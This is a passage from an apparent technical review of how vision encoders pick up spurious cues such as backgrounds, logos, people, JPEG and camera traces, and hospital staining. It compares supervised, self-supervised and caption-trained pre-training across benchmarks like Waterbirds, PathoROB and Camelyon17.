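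Most of the bird features in a Waterbirds classifier come from ImageNet. An ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy after DFR fitted a head to it. Training the encoder on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. The 91.1% above comes from a separate comparison in the same study. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pre-trained on the full ImageNet of about 22,000 classes, training on Waterbirds raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%. Many of the species in Waterbirds are classes in the full ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pre-training.

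On the other three datasets, training the encoder on the task improved the refitted score of every model tested, but did not consistently make the spurious cue easier to predict. A refitted head could predict the background in Waterbirds, or the region in FMoW, about as well after training as before, and with many encoders it became worse at predicting gender in CelebA. This is evidence against the idea that training on biased labels makes an encoder represent the spurious cue more strongly, at least when the encoder starts from ImageNet weights.

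Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly in line with average accuracy across 78 models on Waterbirds, another 78 on CelebA and 40 on FMoW. A generally more accurate encoder is therefore likely to represent the core cue better, whether or not it learned from labels.

### Five starting points for a ResNet-50

To isolate the effect of pre-training, Izmailov and colleagues changed only the starting weights of a ResNet-50. One network started from random weights, one from supervised pre-training, and three from self-supervised pre-training with DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. (Barlow Twins matches the features of two views of an image while making different features as uncorrelated as possible.) All the pre-training used ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They then trained each network on the biased task and refitted its head.

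Supervised pre-training gave the best results, but the self-supervised methods were close behind. Networks trained from random initialization did poorly on Waterbirds and FMoW. They also came last on CelebA, but by a much smaller margin, probably because CelebA has enough training images for a network to learn about faces and hair, while Waterbirds is too small for it to learn about birds.

A head refitted on balanced data could thus recover the core cue about equally well from all four pre-trained encoders, with no sign that pre-training on labels had removed it. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR result. Supervised training lost the harder cue there because the encoder was trained on the labels of the biased task itself, and the easy cue matched those labels without exception. ImageNet's labels, by contrast, distinguish many kinds of bird, so an encoder trained to predict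 them benefits from learning the birds' shapes.

Izmailov and colleagues used one set of training settings for each dataset, adapted from earlier work on supervised ResNet-50s. Those settings may have suited models with supervised pre-training better than the others, so a small lead for supervised pre-training is weak evidence that it is better.

### A self-supervised advantage after fine-tuning

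Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, reached a more favourable conclusion about self-supervision. They fine-tuned seven encoders on five datasets, training 1,330 models. Two of the datasets, iWildCam and DomainNet, have not yet been described in this report. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, and the test photographs come from cameras that are not in the training data. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in six styles, such as paintings and clip art, and the test uses a style left out of training.

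They trained each encoder with five algorithms. Three are versions of ordinary training with different augmentation, including mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The other two are GroupDRO and CORAL, which makes the features of different groups statistically similar. The table averages their published scores over all five. It gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, accuracy for Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and macro F1 for iWildCam, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones:

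| Dataset | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, MoCo | ViT-B, supervised | ViT-B, MoCo | ViT-B, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.1 | 85.6 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| FMoW | 35.6 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 39.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| iWildCam | 29.8 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| DomainNet | 38.4 | 41.1 | 46.5 | 44.9 | 40.4 |

With ImageNet-1k, the self-supervised encoders lead on Waterbirds and FMoW for both architectures. On iWildCam and DomainNet, the supervised vision transformer is ahead of both self-supervised ones, by as much as 12 points, while the supervised ResNet-50 is behind MoCo. (The Camelyon17 averages are less certain, because three of the published CORAL results are identical to those for mixup, down to the standard deviations.)

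Ziquan Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising animals and objects in new settings requires high-level features that models learn from labels. They think the masked autoencoder does well on tissue and satellite images, which usually have no dominant object, because it learns from patches. This explanation fits the scores for the vision transformers, but it does not explain why the supervised ResNet-50 scores lower than MoCo on iWildCam.

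Pre-training on more labelled data often helped more than switching to self-supervision. A ViT-B pre-trained with labels on the full ImageNet averaged 89.5% on Waterbirds, ahead of every self-supervised encoder in the study. The table compares encoders pre-trained on the same images with and without labels, which is the fair test of self-supervision, but a practitioner can choose an encoder pre-trained on more labelled data.

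### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share Waterbirds, FMoW and the ResNet-50, but differ in most other respects:

| | Izmailov and colleagues | Ziquan Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures compared across pre-training methods | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 |
| Self-supervised methods compared on a fixed architecture | DINO, SimCLR, Barlow Twins | MoCo, masked autoencoder |
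| Training on the biased task | Whole network, ordinary training | Whole network, five algorithms |
| Sampling on Waterbirds | Original proportions | Equal groups in each batch for ordinary training |
| Head used for the score | Refitted on balanced held-out images | Trained together with the encoder |
| Training settings | Fixed for each dataset | Searched for each encoder and algorithm |
| Result on Waterbirds | Supervised slightly ahead | Self-supervised ahead |

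Architecture alone cannot explain the disagreement, since MoCo also led when the encoder was a ResNet-50. The two comparisons used different self-supervised methods, so the training objective could matter. Izmailov and colleagues included masked autoencoders in their wider set of models, but not in the ResNet-50 comparison. The masked autoencoder had the highest score on FMoW and the lowest on iWildCam, so a result for one method may not hold for another.

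How the head learns is a more likely explanation for the Waterbirds results. With ordinary fine-tuning and standard augmentation, MoCo's vision transformer scored 84.7% and the supervised one 76.3%. With GroupDRO, they scored 86.7% and 87.0%. For the ResNet-50, MoCo's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5 with GroupDRO. GroupDRO probably could not have closed the gap so easily if the supervised encoders had lacked features for the birds. Izmailov and colleagues found that GroupDRO mainly improved the head, so much of the self-supervised lead may come from how the classifiers weighted their features.

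Sampling the groups equally can lead the network to memorise the smallest group. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so the sampler must show each one about 21 times in a pass through the data to fill a quarter of every batch with them. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, equal sampling left worst-group accuracy at 67.7%, no better than ordinary training, unless they stopped training early. DFR avoids this problem by refitting on images that the encoder has not trained on.

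On FMoW the difference is harder to attribute. MoCo's lead over supervised training with a ResNet-50 was one point, about the size of the variation between runs. The masked autoencoder's four-point lead over the supervised transformer is more convincing, and Izmailov and colleagues did not include that method in their ResNet-50 comparison. Shi and colleagues found supervised training ahead by six points on the original FMoW, but they trained their encoders on FMoW rather than ImageNet.

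### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that whether pre-training helps depends on the kind of distribution shift. They call a shift in-support if the training distribution could reasonably have produced every test image. For example, cats might be mostly indoors in training and mostly outdoors in testing. A shift is out-of-support if some test images are unlike anything in training, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken during the day. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of image but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

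They derive the rule from logistic regression. Suppose that all training images lie in a subspace W of the possible inputs, so that in some directions their value is always zero. Every step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of training images, and cannot change them in those directions. The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W)

where w* depends only on the training data and w₀ is the starting point, which can be random or come from pre-training.

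For example, suppose two numbers describe each photograph, and the second is always 0 in daylight. Training on daytime photographs might bring the first weight to 1.5 from any starting point. The second weight keeps its initial value, say 1 after pre-training and −1 after a random start. Both classifiers give the daytime photograph (1, 0) a score of 1.5, but they give the night photograph (0.4, 0.8) scores of 1.4 and −0.2, so they disagree about its label. Unlike the second number, the background in Waterbirds varies in the training data, so in this model the training data alone determine its weight, and a better starting point cannot reduce it.

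The proof assumes that the training loss has a minimum. This excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would keep lowering the loss. Deep networks often fit their training data perfectly, and their features change during fine-tuning, so the theorem motivates the experiments but does not prove the rule for such networks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it, with models trained from scratch as the baseline. They first compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained from scratch. The largest pre-trained model has a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings, some pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs similar to the original, none had more than 1.80 points.

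They then altered ImageNet to produce four shifts:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are common and 500 rare | The rare and common classes swap | In-support |
| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
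| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

After fine-tuning, pre-trained vision transformers had close to zero effective robustness on the first two shifts and a substantial amount on the other two. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues made the tint match the class in 90% of training images, pre-training did help somewhat. They suggest that images with mismatched tints were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that the pre-trained models could generalise better from the few such images.

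That may also explain why pre-training matters so much on Waterbirds. All four pairings of bird and background appear in training, which makes the shift in-support, but only 56 training images, about 1%, show waterbirds on land. A network that already recognises birds can learn more from those 56 images than one that starts from random weights. The Waterbirds studies also report plain worst-group accuracy, which rises when an encoder gets better in general, whereas effective robustness removes that improvement.

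To test the rule on natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from those in a shifted test set, and used it to find the shifted images that resembled ImageNet photographs. On drawings and artistic renditions, pre-training gave much more effective robustness on the images that looked different from ImageNet than on those that resembled it. The second group was small, with only 162 of 50,889 images for ImageNet Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, pre-training gave little effective robustness on either group, perhaps because its photographs are harder than ImageNet's but of the same kind.

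The study does not compare self-supervised with supervised pre-training. Its main encoders are CLIP, which learned from captions, and AugReg, a vision transformer pre-trained on labels. If the rule holds for self-supervised encoders too, a better encoder alone will not stop a classifier from using a cue that predicts the labels in its fine-tuning data.

### Correcting the bias in the fine-tuning data

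If pre-training and bias correction address different faults, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a classifier must handle images from later years and from regions that are rare in training. They used a CLIP ResNet-50 to address the later years and DFR to address the rare regions. Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either had corrected alone.

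Their other remedy is to replace the biased data with a small unbiased set. For CelebA, they took 32 photographs of women and used an image generator to change the hair from blond to dark or the reverse. A mask kept the generator from changing anything outside the hair. Each of the resulting 64 images had a nearly identical counterpart with the opposite label, so age, hairstyle and other attributes could not predict hair colour.

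Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on the 64 images, whose edited pairs removed the bias, gave a classifier with high overall accuracy and much higher worst-group accuracy than its overall accuracy would predict. The classifier also worked on men, although it had seen none during fine-tuning, because pre-training let it extrapolate from women. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also became more robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

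The result depended on more data than the set of 64. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which someone with only 64 could not do. The method also requires knowing what to hold constant. A simpler set of photographs of women, half blond and half dark-haired, with no edited pairs, also made CLIP more robust, but by a smaller amount.

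### How fine-tuning distorts features

Pre-training can help with extrapolation only if the useful features survive fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues showed that they may not. A small hypothetical network illustrates how they can be lost. It outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ belong to the encoder and v is the head. The correct value for all three is 1. Pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, but the new head starts at v = 0. In the training images, x₂ is always 0.

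Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Training never changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in the training images. The network's predictions are then exactly right on those images. For an unfamiliar image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because the head adjusted to an encoder that changed in only one direction.

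Fitting the head first avoids this. v reaches 1 while the encoder is frozen, so no error remains and further fine-tuning changes nothing. But this protects features only for unfamiliar inputs. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' in-support experiments, the training data were biased, so a head fitted to them started out biased too, and fitting it before fine-tuning brought no more effective robustness than plain fine-tuning.

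They note that averaging a fine-tuned CLIP with the original, which classifies from class names alone, can help even when the fine-tuning data are biased, because the original was not trained on them.

### Tests with newer encoders

Recent studies have mostly repeated the tests of the classification head. Holstege and colleagues extended their whitening experiments to a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO. Whitening again improved the linear probe on Waterbirds and CelebA, although on CelebA it did no better than scaling each feature to the same variance. Using a self-supervised encoder therefore does not remove the head's tendency to rely more on high-variance cues.

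*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) fitted heads to four frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained vision transformer, on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ordinary heads had worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84% across settings. For methods designed to resist spurious cues, the averages ranged from 63% to 95%. These ranges suggest that the choice of head still matters a great deal, though they don't show how the encoders rank.

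DFR also works with DINOv2 features. *$A^2$* (2026) tested this on Spawrious, a benchmark of dog images in which breed and location are correlated during training. On one of its hard versions, refitted heads scored 86.1% with a small DINOv2 transformer and 90.1% with a medium-sized one.

With very little training data, the ranking of encoders can change from one dataset to the next. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on one real image per class. Of four encoders, DINOv2 scored highest on Spawrious (68.1%, against 31.8% for MoCo v3) but lowest on Waterbirds (57.1%, against 67.4% for MoCo v3). The scores varied by several points between runs. When the paper used one synthetic image per class instead, MoCo v3 reached 77.8% on Waterbirds with no variation between runs. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the Waterbirds validation images, so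 that classifier may have labelled every image as a landbird.

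## People, logos, cameras and hospitals: cues found in released encoders

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks test for a cue that someone has already identified and labelled, so they can miss other cues that a released encoder may respond to. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues by examining why an encoder treats two images as similar. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute to which several of the researchers belong.

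### How BiLRP explains a similarity

An encoder Φ turns two images, x and x′, into vectors, and the dot product of these vectors measures how similar the images are. A method called BiLRP divides that number among pairs of places, one in each image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces one output of a network back through its layers and splits it among the pixels that produced it. BiLRP applies LRP to every feature k in both images and combines the results:

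BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each contribution in the first image by each contribution in the second. In an invented example, two photographs both show a person holding a fish, and the encoder has only two features:

| | Fish, photo 1 | Person, photo 1 | Fish, photo 2 | Person, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

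Feature 1 has a value of 1.0 in both photographs, and feature 2 has values of 0.4 and 0.5, so the similarity is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The two people contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 60% of it, so the encoder matches these photographs mostly by the people. The two fish contribute 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.22, and the remaining 0.26 comes from pairing the person in one photograph with the fish in the other.

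BiLRP can reveal a cue that nobody has labelled, but a person still has to inspect the result and decide whether the cue is spurious. It explains one pair of images at a time, so a separate test has to measure how much the cue affects a classifier.

### Fish, people and logos

Kauffmann and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 encoders: SimCLR, Barlow Twins, CLIP and one trained on ImageNet labels. In photographs of coho salmon, SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the bodies of the people holding the fish, CLIP matched their faces, and the label-trained encoder matched the fish. In photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP matched a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks.

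To measure the consequences, they fitted linear heads to distinguish 16 kinds of fish and eight kinds of truck, then changed the test images. They added the logo to every truck image. For the fish, they kept only photographs with a person in them and reweighted the classes to make them more equal. Since every remaining fish photograph includes a person, a person's presence no longer indicates which fish it is.

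| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Label-trained | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

On the fish, SimCLR lost 3.6 points and Barlow Twins 7.5, compared with 2.0 for the label-trained encoder. Only CLIP lost much accuracy to the logo. (The supplement's text gives truck accuracies that are 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than these for the same encoders.)

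Part of each drop on the fish comes from the reweighting. The label-trained encoder scored 81.9% on photographs without people, so it did worse on both subsets than on the full set, which can happen only if the classes are weighted differently. The reweighted set is also small, because each of the 16 classes counts for at most ten photographs. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than the label-trained encoder, which corresponds to fewer than three photographs, and Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more, or about nine photographs.

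The kinds of mistakes are more convincing evidence. On the photographs with people, more than 70% of the mistakes by SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the fish to one of the six classes most often photographed with people, such as coho and tench, compared with 55.4% for the label-trained encoder. When every truck had the logo, 55.1% of CLIP's mistakes were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

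Kauffmann and colleagues describe the fish features in SimCLR and Barlow Twins as suppressed. The suppression cannot be complete, since both encoders still identified more than three-quarters of the fish when the people gave little help, and guessing among 16 classes would be right about 6% of the time. The heads had also learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which people help to identify the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues did not refit the heads on balanced photographs, which would have shown how much of the lost accuracy was due to the encoder.

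For CLIP, they changed the encoder instead, removing five of the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 85%. Removing 20 channels rather than five lowered both scores to 81.2%.

### Why the encoders rely on different cues

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the reliance on people to the random crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match. A person in the middle of an image appears in most crops, so the encoder can match the crops by the person alone, while a logo in the corner is usually missing from at least one crop.

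Random crops can include the centre of a photograph far more often than a point near its corner. If each crop is half as wide and half as high as the photograph, every crop includes the central point. A point one-twentieth of the width from the left edge and one-twentieth of the height from the bottom falls inside only 1% of crops, and inside both crops of a pair only once in 10,000 pairs.

Legible text and recognisable faces often help CLIP match a photograph with its caption, so its training encourages it to encode them wherever they appear.

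These explanations are plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test the first by retraining SimCLR or Barlow Twins with different crops. The first explanation also does not show why the encoders preferred the person to the fish, which is often near the centre too. It does not imply that self-supervised encoders ignore text in general. MoCo v3 lost a lot of accuracy on images with Li and colleagues' watermarks, which ran across the centre, where most crops include them.

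Reliance on text can cause errors in medical imaging. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and captions, as the encoder for a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Using BiLRP, they found that the encoder matched X-rays of infected patients by the writing on the images. All the positive X-rays came from one collection, and nearly all the negative ones in the training set came from another. The writing therefore helped separate the two classes in training, and the encoder's features made it easy for the classifier to use. The classifier correctly rejected all 45 negative test images from the second collection but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images from the first. Its overall accuracy of 88.6% did not reveal this problem.

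### Traces of cameras and files

Some cues are too faint for people to see. JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing leave small patterns in the pixels, as do a camera's lens and sensor. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 released encoders for these traces. Others had trained the encoders, 24 with captions, 11 with ImageNet labels and 12 with the self-supervised methods DINO, DINOv2 or MoCo v3.

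Ramos and colleagues' first measure, metadata prediction, is the accuracy with which a linear head identifies a setting from the frozen features. For processing settings, they applied one at random to each ImageNet photograph, so the subject gave no clue to the setting. With six JPEG settings, for example, guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

Camera settings can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the camera and its settings. The subject of a photograph is often correlated with the equipment used. For example, people tend to photograph birds with long lenses. To keep the head from using the subject, they masked the central 95% of each image, leaving only a border. They also made sure that no photographer had images in both the training and test sets.

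Caption-trained encoders usually retained the most information about processing, and several identified the JPEG setting with more than 80% accuracy. Some label-trained encoders also scored highly, and the self-supervised ones generally scored lowest. The three types differed less in how much information they retained about cameras. All the caption-trained encoders identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. No self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%, but self-supervised encoders had the best scores for some camera settings.

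The second measure, semantic distraction, tests whether a trace interferes with recognising the subject. The classifier is a vote among the training images with the most similar features. Suppose the test image is a heavily compressed photograph of a tench. Ramos and colleagues ran the test in two ways:

- In the helpful arrangement, the other tench photographs have the same compression as the test image, and photographs of everything else have a different one.
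- In the harmful arrangement, photographs of everything else have the same compression as the test image, and the other tench photographs have a different one.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up study, define distraction as the difference between the two accuracies:

Δ = | A_helpful − A_harmful |

If the classifier scored 80% in the first arrangement and 74% in the second, the distraction would be six percentage points. If compression did not affect an encoder's features, its distraction would be zero.

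Caption-trained encoders were again the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least, and JPEG compression had the largest effect. But when Ramos and colleagues assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. The trace does serious harm when it correlates with the label, as the background does in Waterbirds.

For cameras, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the matching photograph among other images. Every encoder did worse when the other images came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below 85% in that condition, even though the matching photograph showed the same scene from the same angle. The distraction score for cameras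 is the difference between the two conditions.

Self-supervised encoders were sometimes more sensitive to camera type than label-trained ones. For a typical Flickr photograph, 58.3% of the ten most similar images under MoCo v3 came from the same type of camera. The share was 54.1% under DINOv2, and 57.1% and 53.1% under two label-trained encoders. CLIP had the highest share, at 70.0%.

### How encoders learn these traces

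Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders trained with labels or captions learn to detect these traces because the traces help predict the label or caption. Photographs of the same kind of object often come from similar sources, with similar compression. The researchers measured the link between JPEG setting and label in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The value was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the full version. Encoders trained on the full version were also more sensitive to the traces, but this is weak evidence by itself because the two versions differ in many other ways.

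Their controlled experiment is much stronger. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed a chosen share of each class's photographs with that setting and the rest with a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on the labels. As the share rose, the features contained more information about the JPEG setting, and compression interfered more with classification. When the link between class and setting was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same artificial link. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would therefore think the network had improved.

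When the JPEG setting was unrelated to the label, a linear head could identify the setting only slightly better than by guessing, and less well than from a network trained on the original ImageNet. Training on labels did not make the network encode compression when compression didn't help predict them. Recompressing the images may also have made the network less sensitive to compression, because every class then included photographs with many different settings, much as augmentation would provide.

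Stojnić and colleagues manipulated only JPEG compression, but networks trained with a strong JPEG link also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. The researchers infer that the networks learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

The researchers found similar links in LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. About 40 million of its images record camera settings. When they grouped the captions into 6,238 topics, images of football tended to have longer focal lengths than images of plots of land. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the link between topic and camera settings had a Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166, and trained encoders on each set with CLIP's method. Camera type consistently interfered most with recognition in encoders trained on the set with the strongest link, and tended to interfere least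 in those trained on the set with the weakest. The effect on metadata prediction was less clear, as stronger links did not always make the settings easier for a linear head to identify.

### Missing labels or stronger augmentation

The low sensitivity of DINO and DINOv2 has two possible explanations. One is that they learn without labels or captions, so a link between compression and subject does not help them in training. The other is that their training recolours, blurs and otherwise alters the images heavily, which damages the traces. Comparing released encoders cannot separate the two explanations, because the self-supervised ones differ from CLIP in both respects.

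Stojnić and colleagues tested augmentation by itself. They trained ResNet-50s on the original ImageNet labels, first with a standard set of alterations and then with colour jitter, greyscale and blur added, as in DINOv2. Both networks learned from labels, so only the alterations differed:

| Measure | Standard alterations | With jitter, greyscale and blur | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the JPEG setting | 37.3% | 30.7% | 16.7% |
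| Identifying the resizing | 63.4% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Identifying the camera manufacturer | 23.8% | 21.4% | 11.1% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | – |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points | – |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 points | – |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.1% |

The extra alterations cut distraction by about half or more and lowered accuracy by less than a point. They removed much less of the information itself, since a linear head predicting the JPEG setting kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The traces had less influence on which images the encoder represented as similar, but a head could still use them if they predicted a label. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras.

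Ramos and colleagues had earlier added similar alterations to CLIP's training, using about 15 million captioned photographs. This greatly reduced both metadata prediction and distraction for processing settings, but the effects for camera settings were smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can therefore lower sensitivity in encoders that learn from labels or captions. Other factors also affect sensitivity, since SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, used no heavy alterations but retained less information about JPEG compression than CLIP did.

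These experiments changed the augmentation but not the supervision, so they don't measure the effect of missing labels. A full test would train one architecture on the same photographs with and without labels, and in each case with and without the three alterations. If the label-free encoder became as sensitive as the label-trained one when both lacked the alterations, augmentation would explain the difference. If it stayed less sensitive, the absence of labels would matter too.

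Contrastive methods are awkward for this test because they learn poorer features without recolouring. A masked autoencoder would be better, since it needs little augmentation, but Ramos and colleagues included none among their 47 encoders. Another useful experiment would vary the artificial link between JPEG setting and class during self-supervised training. If labels are what teach an encoder to use compression, strengthening the link should affect a self-supervised encoder much less than a supervised one.

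Compression and camera traces can help an encoder even when it trains without labels, because two crops of a photograph come from the same camera and the same file. Stojnić and colleagues say this is why DINO and DINOv2 are less sensitive to these traces but not immune. In Luthra and colleagues' terms, the trace is a stable feature unless the alterations to the crops disturb it.

Stojnić and colleagues also tried to remove the traces from finished encoders. They added a linear layer after the encoder and trained it to prevent a classifier from identifying the JPEG setting while changing the features as little as possible. This also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. Reducing reliance on one trace did not increase reliance on another, whereas Li and colleagues had found that this often happened with visible cues. On corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, the layer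 helped CLIP and other sensitive encoders most, but it sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

### Hospitals in tissue images

Traces of this kind matter most when a classifier has to work on images from many sources, as in pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. The Camelyon17 dataset shows such differences. Several groups have released encoders pre-trained on very large collections of tissue images, often called pathology foundation models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that most recent ones use the training methods of DINOv2 or its successor.

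De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly such encoders group images by hospital. They took 2,000 patches showing five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre:

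R = same cancer type / same centre

A value above 1 means that similarity depends more on cancer type than on the centre. Only one of the encoders, Virchow2, exceeded 1.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in 2026, uses a different index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives its formula:

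RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same class but come from another centre, and OS is the number that have another class but come from the same centre. Both numbers exclude neighbours that match on both class and centre or on neither.

Suppose that 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its class and its centre, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the centre and 10 share neither. The first index is (20 + 5) / (20 + 15) = 0.71, and the second is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. For the same neighbours, the first exceeds 1 exactly when the second exceeds 0.5. Encoders differ more on the second index, because neighbours that share both class and centre, as patches from the same slide always do, pull the first towards 1.

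The table combines the results of de Jong and colleagues with the PathoROB scores that Filiot and colleagues measured. The two percentages are the accuracies of a linear classifier on the frozen features:

| Encoder | Index of de Jong and colleagues | Centre identified | Cancer type identified | PathoROB, average | PathoROB, Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.469 | 0.019 |
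| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.476 | 0.011 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.757 | 0.544 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 0.858 | 0.799 |

All four encoders retain enough information to identify the centre almost every time, but they differ greatly in how much the centre affects similarity. On the Camelyon images, when a neighbour in Phikon-v2's features shared only the class (tumour or normal tissue) or only the hospital with an image, it almost always shared the hospital. Filiot and colleagues also clustered the model's features without labels, and the clusters corresponded partly to the hospitals and not at all to whether the tissue contained tumour.

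The PathoROB benchmark covers 20 encoders, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 patches. BIFOLD, one of the institutions behind it, reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88% to 98% accuracy and that no encoder was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that scores on PathoROB's robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

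BIFOLD also found that encoders trained on images and pathology reports were among the most robust, but in the camera tests, caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. The difference may come from the text, since a pathology report describes the tissue, while a web caption can be associated with a particular kind of source or camera. Whatever the cause, training without labels or text does not guarantee the lowest sensitivity to how an image was made.

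Self-supervised training could favour a hospital trace for the same reason it could favour a camera trace. Two crops from one slide share a stain and scanner, which also distinguish them from crops of many other slides. The alterations weaken this cue but evidently do not remove it. De Jong and colleagues and Filiot and colleagues did not train a comparable encoder with labels on the same slides, so we cannot tell from their results whether labels would have weakened or strengthened the traces.

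### Effects on diagnosis

To find out whether hospital traces cause errors, de Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type and examined the neighbours that had led to the wrong answer. For this test they used breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

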